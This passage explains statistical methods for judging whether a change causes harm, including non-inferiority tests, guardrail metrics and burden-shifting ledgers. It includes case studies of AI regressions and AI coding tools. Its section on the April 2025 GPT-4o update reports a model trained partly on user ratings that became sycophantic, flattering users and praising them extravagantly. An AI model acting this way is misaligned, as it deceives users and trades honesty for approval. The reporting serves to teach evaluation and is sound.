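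If the new assistant truly raised the complaint rate from 5% to 6%, a test this small would produce a significant result only about one time in four. *Making 'null effects' informative* calls it a common mistake to treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. This mistake also gives a team that wants to release its change a reason to test fewer people, because a smaller test is less likely to detect harm.

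A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the change makes things worse by at least the agreed margin. The change passes only if the data rule this out, which in practice means that the whole confidence interval has to lie on the safe side of the margin. Testing fewer people widens the interval and so makes the change less likely to pass. With a margin of 0.5 points, the retailer's small test fails because its interval extends to 3.2.

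The number of customers needed follows from the complaint rate p, the margin, and two constants from the bell curve. These are 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 for 80% power, which is the chance of passing if the change does no harm at all:

Customers per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a 5% complaint rate and a margin of 0.5 points, this is 6.18 × 0.095 ÷ 0.000025, or about 23,500 customers in each group. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a stricter 95% interval, which would raise the 23,500 to about 29,800.

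With 23,500 customers per group, the new assistant passes if its complaint rate is no more than about 0.17 points above the old one's. Its chance of passing depends on what it really does:

| True change in the complaint rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.2 points | 97% |
| No change | 80% |
| Rises by 0.2 points | 43% |
| Rises by 0.5 points (the margin) | 5% |

Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because most errors make the two groups look alike. The European Medicines Agency notes that this differs crucially from a test of improvement, where the same errors do not make a false success more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If a fifth of the retailer's customers in the new group reached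 the old assistant by mistake, a true rise of 0.5 points would look like 0.4, and the chance of passing would go from one in 20 to about one in eight.

### Spotify's decision rule

Most tests have several metrics, and a team needs to know in advance which combinations of results permit a release. Schultzberg and colleagues set out the rule that Spotify uses. It sorts metrics into four types, and a change has to meet all four conditions:

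| Type of metric | Condition for release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has significantly improved | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | Every one has passed its non-inferiority test | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None has significantly worsened | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | No test shows a fault in the experiment | Whether the groups have the planned sizes |

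The quality tests catch some of the errors that hide differences between groups. If the retailer planned an even split of 47,000 customers and finds 24,200 in one group and 22,800 in the other, the imbalance is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The new assistant may be crashing for some customers before the system records them, so the data would leave out the people it served worst.

Spotify also applies the deterioration test to every success and guardrail metric, partly to protect against margins that are too generous. Suppose a larger company tests 200,000 customers per group and finds that complaints rose by 0.2 points, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.3. The change passes its non-inferiority test, but it has almost certainly made complaints more common, so the deterioration test would block it.

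For metrics that have no margin, such as crashes, the rule requires only "no significant worsening", which is a weaker standard. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this standard provides no evidence of safety, but they defend it as a practical compromise that lets the company detect large regressions without asking every team to choose a margin for every metric.

Testing more metrics produces more false positives, so statisticians usually require stronger evidence for each one. Success metrics need this correction because an improvement in any one of them is enough to approve the change. If a change has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent success metrics shows a significant improvement at the 5% level is 23%, so Spotify divides that level by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need the correction, because a change must pass all of them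 and each added guardrail gives a harmful change another chance to fail.

For the same reason, a harmless change also has more chances to fail. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, the chance that a harmless change passes all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or under 11%. Teams therefore have to correct the power. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each guardrail and success metric needs:

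Power = 1 − β ÷ (G + 1)

The chance that at least one test fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so this correction keeps the total at or below β. With four guardrails, one success metric and a β of 20%, each test may fail a good change only 4% of the time and so needs 96% power. The second constant in the formula for group size rises from 0.842 to 1.751, and the retailer needs about 43,800 customers per group, 86% more than before. Without the correction, if the tests were independent, a good change would pass all five only a third of the time. Deterioration and quality tests can also raise false alarms, and allowing a total of 5% for these raises the requirement to about 46,600 customers per group.

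Schultzberg and colleagues checked the correction in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further tests, aiming to release at least 80% of good changes. When the metrics were independent, the uncorrected design released 26% of good changes and the corrected design released 86%. When all the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the uncorrected design released 62% and the corrected design 95%. With metrics this correlated, the corrected design tests more people than necessary because it allows for the worst case.

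The retailer receives 10,000 tickets a month. Even if every ticket came from a different customer, a test with 43,800 people in each group would take nearly nine months. With the same power, the smallest margin it could test in one month is about 1.5 points, which would mean tolerating a rise in complaints from 5% to as much as 6.5%. Teams often respond by leaving a metric out of the formal rule and looking at it anyway. Schultzberg and colleagues object that this only makes the risk harder to manage. It would be more honest for the retailer to state that a one-month test can't rule out a one-point rise, and then decide whether that is acceptable.

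### Who sets the margin, and how losses add up

The team that built a change should not choose the margin alone, because a wide margin makes the test easier to pass and lets it use a smaller sample. At Spotify, experimenters are free to set the margin, and Schultzberg and colleagues describe choosing it as a common challenge.

Medicine has more developed conventions for deciding how much loss to accept. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe two limits that regulators ask investigators to work out. The first is the largest loss that would still preserve part of the existing treatment's benefit, typically at least half. The second is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable, given the new treatment's other advantages. Investigators should use the smaller of the two.

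The retailer could do the same. If introducing the old assistant cut complaints from 6% to 5%, keeping half of that benefit gives a margin of 0.5 points. The second limit is a judgement about how many extra complaints are worth the money saved. The people who handle complaints and some customers should help make that judgement before anyone sees the results. Staying within the margin isn't enough to justify release. The European Medicines Agency notes that a treatment that passes still needs an overall assessment of benefits and risks.

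Even with these conventions, medical margins are often wide. Gladstone and Vach simulated each of 174 non-inferiority trials 10,000 times to estimate how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than the standard one. The median across trials was 56%. This figure counts even tiny losses and depends heavily on their assumption that 69% of the new treatments were worse to begin with. Under that assumption, the share of worse treatments fell on average to 52% among those that passed. When they assumed that half were worse to begin with, it fell to 36%.

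Small losses can then accumulate, because each new treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. Medical researchers call this biocreep. Suppose a company with enough customers tests 20 changes in a year, each with the 0.5-point margin and 80% power, and each truly raises complaints by 0.2 points. Eight or nine of them will pass and be released, raising the complaint rate from 5% to about 6.7%. Spotify's extra deterioration test would not catch these changes, because a change that passes a test of this size cannot also show a statistically significant rise in complaints.

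A company could divide a yearly allowance of 0.5 points among the 20 changes, but each test would then need 400 times as many customers, or 9.4 million per group. It would need fewer customers if it kept one random group on January's version all year and compared it with customers on the current version. This comparison measures the total effect of all the changes, but the group kept on January's version misses every improvement. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins on the original trials against placebo as well as the most recent comparison between drugs.

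### Changes that are neutral on average

A guardrail can hold steady because gains for some users offset losses for others. The retailer could check for this by comparing the groups it already tracks, but the effect may differ between groups it has never thought to compare. LinkedIn therefore added to its A/B tests a measure of inequality that does not require a list of groups. *Fairness through experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

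The measure is the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions. If x is each user's value on some metric, such as visits to the site, then:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1 ÷ (1 − ε)) ÷ (average of x)

The index is zero when everyone has the same value, and it rises with inequality. The number ε (which can't be exactly 1 in this formula) sets how much inequality matters to the person making the decision. When ε is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

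A = 1 − (average of √x)² ÷ (average of x)

Suppose half the members in the control group visit 4 times a month and the other half 16 times. The average is 10 visits and the average square root is 3, so A is 1 − 3² ÷ 10, or 0.10. In the group given a new feature, half the members visit 3 times and the other half 17 times. The average is still 10, so comparing averages shows no change, but A is higher, at about 0.14.

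LinkedIn chose ε by asking people about trade-offs. In one example, a site expects a million visits a week, with 95% of them from the more active half of its members. It could reduce that share to 70%, but only by losing some visits overall. Someone who would accept a drop to 750,000 visits has an ε of about 0.5, while someone who would go no lower than 910,000 has an ε of about 0.2. Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of visits. This approximation works best when inequality is low. In the earlier example, where the index rises by 0.043, the exact equivalent is a loss of 4.8% of visits.

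A test can also mislead if it covers only some users. If a feature goes only to moderately and highly active members, and helps the moderately active ones, inequality falls within the test. But inequality may rise across the whole site, because the least active members get nothing. LinkedIn therefore also estimates how the inequality index would change for all members if everyone eligible received the feature.

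Saint-Jacques and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments at LinkedIn over more than a year and found that changes with no average effect often affected some users. One team promoted a feature without reducing the average use of anything else on the site, but inequality in engagement rose and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the feature. The researchers do not report how common such cases were. Teams often had not intended their experiments' effects on inequality, good or bad. Each month, staff reviewed the experiments with the largest effects and met their owners to discuss the causes. Faster pages and an app for slow connections, for example, tended to help the least active members most.

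The index also misses some harms. It depends only on the overall distribution, so it would not change if the members who visited 4 times and those who visited 16 times swapped places, even though half of them would have lost 12 visits. It also stays the same if everyone's visits halve. A fall in inequality need not mean that anyone is better off. LinkedIn reduced inequality by bundling notifications, which mainly affected its most active members. A team should read the index alongside the average and identify which members account for any change.

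### Short-term proxies that point in different directions

Most A/B tests end before the outcomes that matter appear. A retailer wants customers to keep buying next year, but a two-week test can measure only ratings and repeat visits. If these early measures are misleading for some customers, a change can pass the test even though those customers later leave.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a check for this, based on past tests in which a company has both the early measure and the long-term outcome. The check counts how often the early measure moves in the right direction overall. It then splits users into segments and calculates a fragility rate, the share of segment results in which the early measure moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users. Amudala tried it on 80 simulated A/B tests, built from an advertising trial with 14 million records and from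 data on 7,176 users of a short-video app:

| | Advertising | Short videos |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests | 50 | 30 |
| Early measure right about the overall direction | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |

On the video app, about two-thirds of the segment results went in the opposite direction, although the overall direction was almost always right. Amudala suggests that very active users may already watch as much as they want, so a change that attracts new viewers has little effect on them or puts them off.

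A company that released every change without looking at any data would have matched the high accuracy in the second row, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests. A useful trial of the method needs a mixture of good and bad changes. The fragility rates are uncertain. Each segment contained only about 48 people if the 30 video tests split the users between them, and Amudala did not correct for the number of comparisons.

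A segment counts as fragile when its early result disagrees with the long-term outcome for everyone, even if it matches the segment's own long-term outcome. Suppose a change helps most customers but drives away the retailer's most loyal ones, whose early ratings fall. Those ratings are accurate for the loyal customers, but the method would still mark the segment as fragile. A high rate is a reason to check the long-term outcome in that segment, because the early measure may be wrong there or may reflect a real loss.

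Netflix provides better evidence on early measures in general. According to Amudala, researchers there used 200 real A/B tests to compare predictions from 14 days of data with outcomes after 63 days. The two were consistent 95% of the time, but the precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches that looked justified at 14 days would not have looked justified at 63 days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

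OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed its A/B test because the test favoured the same thing that the training rewarded. OpenAI improves such a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement.

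The update included other changes, such as better use of memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a candidate known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

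The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Staff opened a discussion channel about the problem. But testers were not required to check for sycophancy, and OpenAI still had no release test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's managers chose to follow the favourable metrics despite a few people's unease.

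The A/B test correctly measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and users did like HH. But a model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the result was little independent evidence that the answers were good. Daily return is also ambiguous, because people may come back for a product that is useful or for one that flatters them.

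The problem became obvious within days:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

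The restored version may not have been a safe baseline. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, describes the earlier version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. A company that compares each update only with the one before can miss this kind of drift, as in biocreep.

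Besides committing to block launches over behaviour, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

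The pressure to increase usage continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Under that pressure, a sycophancy metric is useful only if a bad result can still block a version that users like.

### Later quality drops that evaluations missed

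Anthropic and OpenAI have since published accounts of other problems that their usual tests did not catch. In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

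The damage was also unevenly spread, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Suppose the fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes 20 more answers wrong in every 100 of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points, too little for most evaluations to detect, but a user whose requests all reach the wrong server sees a drop of 20 points. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes had helped hide the problem. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that customers use.

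In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again. This time Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three deliberate changes, each meant to save time, money or words:

| Change | Purpose | What checks showed beforehand | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Slightly less capable, much faster | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | No fault found, though a bug made the deletion repeat at every turn | 26 March to 10 April |
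| An instruction to write less | Shorter answers | No loss in several weeks of testing | 16 to 20 April |

The third change shows why the choice of side-effect metrics matters. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, which the company could have measured from the start, and it withdrew the instruction. With the first change, by contrast, the company knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Anthropic has promised broader evaluations, gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

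OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, usually in metaphors. The increase was a side effect of a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as common in its responses as in others.

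The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. Some of the model's own answers became training data for later versions, which can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often. The word did little harm, but a team that checks a reward's effects only in the setting where it applies would miss a more serious habit that spread the same way.

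In all these cases, people noticed the problem before the companies' metrics showed it. This suggests that companies should treat complaints as a metric, with a baseline and someone responsible for reading them. Anthropic said in both of its accounts that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. These cases don't show that evaluations rarely work, because companies write post-mortems about failures and seldom describe the faults their tests caught in time.

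### What a live test leaves out

Some harms take longer to appear than a test lasts. A customer may be pleased with a confident answer today and discover in a month that it was wrong. New features can also attract interest that soon fades, so early figures may look better or worse than later ones. After the release, the retailer can keep a small group of customers on the old assistant and compare them with those using the new one until the outcome has had time to appear.

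A test that randomises customers also measures outcomes only for customers, so it misses harms to staff and others outside the test. It can miss harms to customers too, if both groups share a resource. For example, if the new assistant sends more people to the phone line, customers in both groups wait longer, and the comparison shows no difference in waiting times.

Guardrails don't protect against kinds of harm that none of them measures. But randomisation makes such harms easier to investigate later, because the two groups remain comparable on anything the company recorded, including things it had no reason to analyse at the time. If someone suspects after the release that the assistant has begun to flatter customers, the retailer can count the flattering replies in each group's stored conversations. It could also look for unexpected changes before the release by giving staff 100 conversations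 from each group, without revealing which assistant wrote them, and asking what seems different.

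## Field studies of burden shifting

An A/B test that compares customers can miss extra work for staff, so researchers also need to follow a task through everyone who handles it. Environmental scientists do something similar with products. The European Commission's *Life Cycle Assessment & the EF methods* explains that a life cycle assessment evaluates a product's environmental impacts from raw material extraction to the end of its life. The assessment therefore includes any harm at disposal that outweighs a reduction at the factory.

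The assessor first sets a system boundary, which determines which stages of a product's life are counted. Suppose a dairy's old bottle causes 120 grams of carbon emissions in manufacture and 10 in disposal, while a new bottle causes 100 and 40. The new bottle saves 20 grams if the boundary is the factory gate, but adds 10 grams if the boundary includes disposal.

The assessor also chooses a functional unit, the useful result used as the basis for comparing totals. If a fifth of the new bottles break on the way to customers, the dairy has to make 1.25 bottles for each one that arrives intact. Emissions are then 140 grams per bottle made but 175 grams per bottle delivered intact, and only the second figure measures emissions for the result the dairy needs.

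For work, the boundary should cover everyone who spends time on a task, including the people who check it, correct it or deal with its consequences, as the retailer's phone staff do. The functional unit should be a finished piece of work that the recipient accepts.

The Commission's methods cover 16 kinds of impact, such as climate change and water use, because a product can improve on one and get worse on another. They still leave out a product's direct effects on human health. Counting the minutes people work is similarly incomplete, since one person can finish far more tired than another after the same hours.

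### A ledger for one piece of work

Suppose a programmer starts using an AI tool to write changes to a shared program. These invented figures give the minutes that each accepted change takes:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author writes the change | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| Reviewer checks it | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Author reworks it after the review | 10 | 30 | +20 |
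| Total | 150 | 135 | −15 |

The tool halves the writing time, saving the author 40 minutes, but the reviewer spends 25 minutes more, so the total time falls by only a tenth. If only a few people know the program well enough to review changes, their time may be worth more than the author's. The project is worse off if a reviewer's minute is worth more than 1.6 of the author's minutes.

The reviewer's workload grows even more if the author uses the saved time to write more changes. At 10 changes a month without the tool, the author works 1,300 minutes and the reviewer 200. At 15 changes a month with the tool, the author works 1,350 minutes and the reviewer 675. A manager who counts finished changes would see output rise by half.

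Rejected work can cancel the time saved. Suppose the reviewer used to accept every change but now rejects one in five. Each rejected change took 105 minutes to write and check, which adds about 26 minutes to each of the four accepted ones. An accepted change then takes 161 minutes, 11 more than without the tool.

### GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program by submitting a pull request, a package of edits that experienced developers review before adding them to the program. Each saved set of edits is called a commit. If reviewers find problems, the contributor usually adds more commits to fix them.

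In June 2021, GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The preview officially supported only some programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares projects in those languages with projects in other languages. The study covers projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, because its employees were likely to have early access.

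| | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript, Go | R, C, C#, C++, Java, PHP, Scala |
| Projects | 1,660 | 1,095 |
| Contributors | 1,186 | 513 |

The study uses difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed from the year before the launch to the year after, then subtracts the control group's change from the treatment group's. If rework rose by 10% in the treatment group and 7% in the control group, the estimated effect of Copilot would be about 3 percentage points. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups and of events that affected both equally.

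Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. Rework, the number of commits added after a pull request's first submission, rose by 2.4% after adjustment for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues also divided contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before the launch:

| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' work |
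|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core developers) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

They conclude that Copilot helped peripheral developers write more, while core developers had to spend more of their time on review. This result resembles the ledger above, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages make it seem.

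The method assumes that, without Copilot, the two groups would have changed in the same way. This is plausible for rework, because the groups did not differ significantly in any month of the year before the launch. Xu and colleagues show no such check for commits or reviews. The rise in rework also became significant only six months after the launch. Gradual adoption would explain the delay, but so would any later event that affected Python and JavaScript projects more than the others.

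The extra reviewing by core developers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.9% to a rise of 14.4%. There is stronger evidence that they reviewed work in 5.4% more projects, so they may have been spreading their attention more widely.

The split between core and peripheral developers creates another problem. People who made unusually many or unusually few commits one year tend to move back toward their usual number the next. This would produce a similar pattern in the commits column even if Copilot had no effect. A fairer test would compare core developers in the supported languages with core developers in the others, but the analysis did not include a separate trend for core developers in the control group.

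Extra reviewing may not explain the drop in commits either. Xu and colleagues estimate that a typical core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would rarely take as long as 164 commits. The number of pull requests from core developers also did not clearly fall, so some of them may have grouped their edits into fewer, larger commits.

The rework result avoids the problem of the split, but it is small and does not show who did the extra work. The researchers could not tell which contributors used Copilot, so their figures average over users and non-users. Copilot dates from 2021, when it completed lines and short blocks of code. Agents now write whole pull requests, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current tools.

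### Coding agents at work in 2026

Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The most detailed evidence on who reviews such work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged (added to the program) per engineer within a year.

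The company reached its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
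|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because volume grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company had earlier, it now has 310. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with written human comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more work while covering a smaller share of pull requests.

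None of this appeared in the count of merged pull requests. The count also left out spending on one of the company's main AI tools, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These results do not rule out a slower decline, such as the code erosion that other researchers have measured in agents' programs, which would burden whoever maintains the code later.

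He et al. are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied it by about 1.5. They had no such comparison group for the changes in review coverage, which affected the whole company at once. Nobody recorded how long reviewers spent on reviews, so the study cannot measure how much reviewing work AI added or saved. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion, but much of that extra time may have been waiting.

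Research on public projects has had mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company, the number of rounds was about the same for both.

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with code review experience, who did not object to AI-written work as such. Respondents were more willing to review it if the contributor explained the change, kept it small, tested it and took responsibility for it afterwards. A contributor who skips those steps leaves them to the reviewer. A project can therefore move some of the burden back to contributors by requiring an explanation and test results before review begins.

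An AI assistant may not reduce reviewers' workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed 2,591 maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source program. Those who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer then handled 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Human contributors sent many more pull requests in the first month, then fewer than in the comparison group, while automated accounts kept sending more. Maintainers merged people's work slightly faster when the AI had reviewed it, but merged automated accounts' work more slowly.

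This may be because quick feedback attracts more submissions. But maintainers chose when to adopt the assistant, and some may have done so because they expected more work. Most of the automated accounts also followed fixed rules, so their results are weak evidence about AI agents.

Future studies may have fewer review records to measure. Some developers now review changes in their conversations with an agent, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that any pull request then holds no record of the review. The software company Zed has turned off pull requests for one of its projects. If a team reviews in private conversations, its recorded review time will fall even if the work has only moved outside the system boundary.

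### Better reports and more work at cURL

The open-source project cURL, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, once paid people who found security flaws in its software. During 2025 and early 2026, it received so many worthless AI-generated reports that it ended this bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

The worthless reports soon became rare, but the work increased. Stenberg (2026), cURL's lead developer, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all involved AI, and most were very good. The share that identified a real vulnerability had returned to 15–16%, at least as high as before the AI reports began. A project that tracked only this share would have concluded that the problem was over.

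By May, cURL was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his post *The pressure* (2026). At a confirmation rate of 15–16%, this means roughly one real vulnerability a week and six or more other reports to check. Stenberg explains in his own post, also called *The pressure* (2026), that for each real vulnerability the team has to verify the claim, write a fix, find out when the fault first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

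The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. The team feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them confirmed, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 8 August 2026. The team still had to pause its assessments again shortly before its September release.

Whether AI made matters worse depends on who is counted. It created more work for the cURL team, but everyone who uses the software benefits whenever the team fixes a flaw that an attacker could have exploited. Those benefits do not give the maintainers more time, and people who find flaws with AI can pass most of the remaining work to them.

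### "Workslop" and work that feels productive

Burden shifting is harder to measure in offices, where few documents get a formal review. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US workers about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, report that 41% recalled receiving a specific example that affected their work, and 53% admitted to sending some.

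Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level or from staff to their managers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that each incident took about two hours to resolve, at a cost of $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% or so of employees who receive workslop, in which case the average over all employees would be about $74 per month.

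Self-reports like these can show that many people believe colleagues are passing work to them, and how they feel about it. They are much weaker evidence of the hours involved. Few people can accurately recall how long they spent on a bad memo last month, and recipients may blame AI for work that a careless colleague wrote unaided. The $186 figure also leaves out any time the sender saved. If the sender saved three hours and the recipient lost two, the company gained an hour, although the recipient still has reason to complain. Two of the three authors work for BetterUp, which used the survey to advertise its services. The answers could still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to want a replication.

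Ranganathan and Ye, of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied one US technology company with 200 employees from April to December 2025. In the passages Willison (2026) quotes in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, workers ran several tasks at once, such as writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and revived projects they had long put off. They felt they were making progress, but they kept switching attention, checking the AI's output and adding to their unfinished tasks.

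Here, the same person may get both the benefit and the burden, because they write less but supervise more. Measuring only time spent could miss the burden, since an hour of constant switching may be more tiring than an hour of steady work. Researchers who spend eight months at a company can discover such a pattern without having listed it in advance. But they cannot tell from one site how common it is, or whether the same people would have taken on as much without AI. To find out, they would need to compare similar teams that adopted the tools at different times.

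### A sensible division of labour, or a temporary cost

A project can benefit even when its reviewers have more work. If peripheral developers can now write routine code, it may make sense for experts to write less and review more. In the ledger above, the project still saves 15 minutes per change. It could share that gain with reviewers by giving them fewer other duties or by making authors do more of the checking. Without some such arrangement, authors save time while reviewers are left with the extra work.

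*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents can take over reviewing and remove the bottleneck in open-source projects, where contributions may wait weeks for a maintainer. If automated reviewers find faults as well as people do, the drop in human review at the company He and colleagues studied saves work. The company could test this by having experienced developers check a random tenth of the changes that no person reviewed and counting the serious faults they find.

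Some of the disruption may pass as teams adapt. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests in public projects that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. Scrutiny improved, but if people did the additional reviews, they spent more time reviewing.

A developer of HAProxy, another open-source program, commented on Stenberg's April post that some of the reported security bugs were over ten years old. He or she expected fewer reports once projects had cleared this backlog. Stenberg was less sure, because developers keep adding new flaws as they fix old ones. A project can find out which is happening by recording the age of each confirmed flaw. If the old flaws run out and reports decline, the extra work was temporary, but if most of the flaws are recent, the project will need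 more maintainers or fewer changes.

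## Whether a worse metric means real damage

A metric can get worse when nobody has come to harm, and people can come to harm while every metric holds steady. Before concluding that a worse reading reflects real damage, a team has to establish five things. Suppose that the retailer's old assistant lost 5 points of accuracy when staff reworded questions, while the retrained one loses 12:

| Link in the chain | Evidence it needs | In the retailer's case |
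|---|---|---|
| The metric moved | A difference larger than normal variation | Staff repeat the test with new questions |
| The change caused the movement | A comparison in which only the change differs | Both assistants answer the same questions under the same settings |
| The metric measures the named property | Agreement with other measures of that property | Staff check that the rewording keeps the meaning and resembles what customers write |
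| The property matters in use | Results from real tasks | Staff count how many tickets contain such wording |
| People came to harm, and by how much | Records of what happened to them | Staff follow up customers who got wrong answers |

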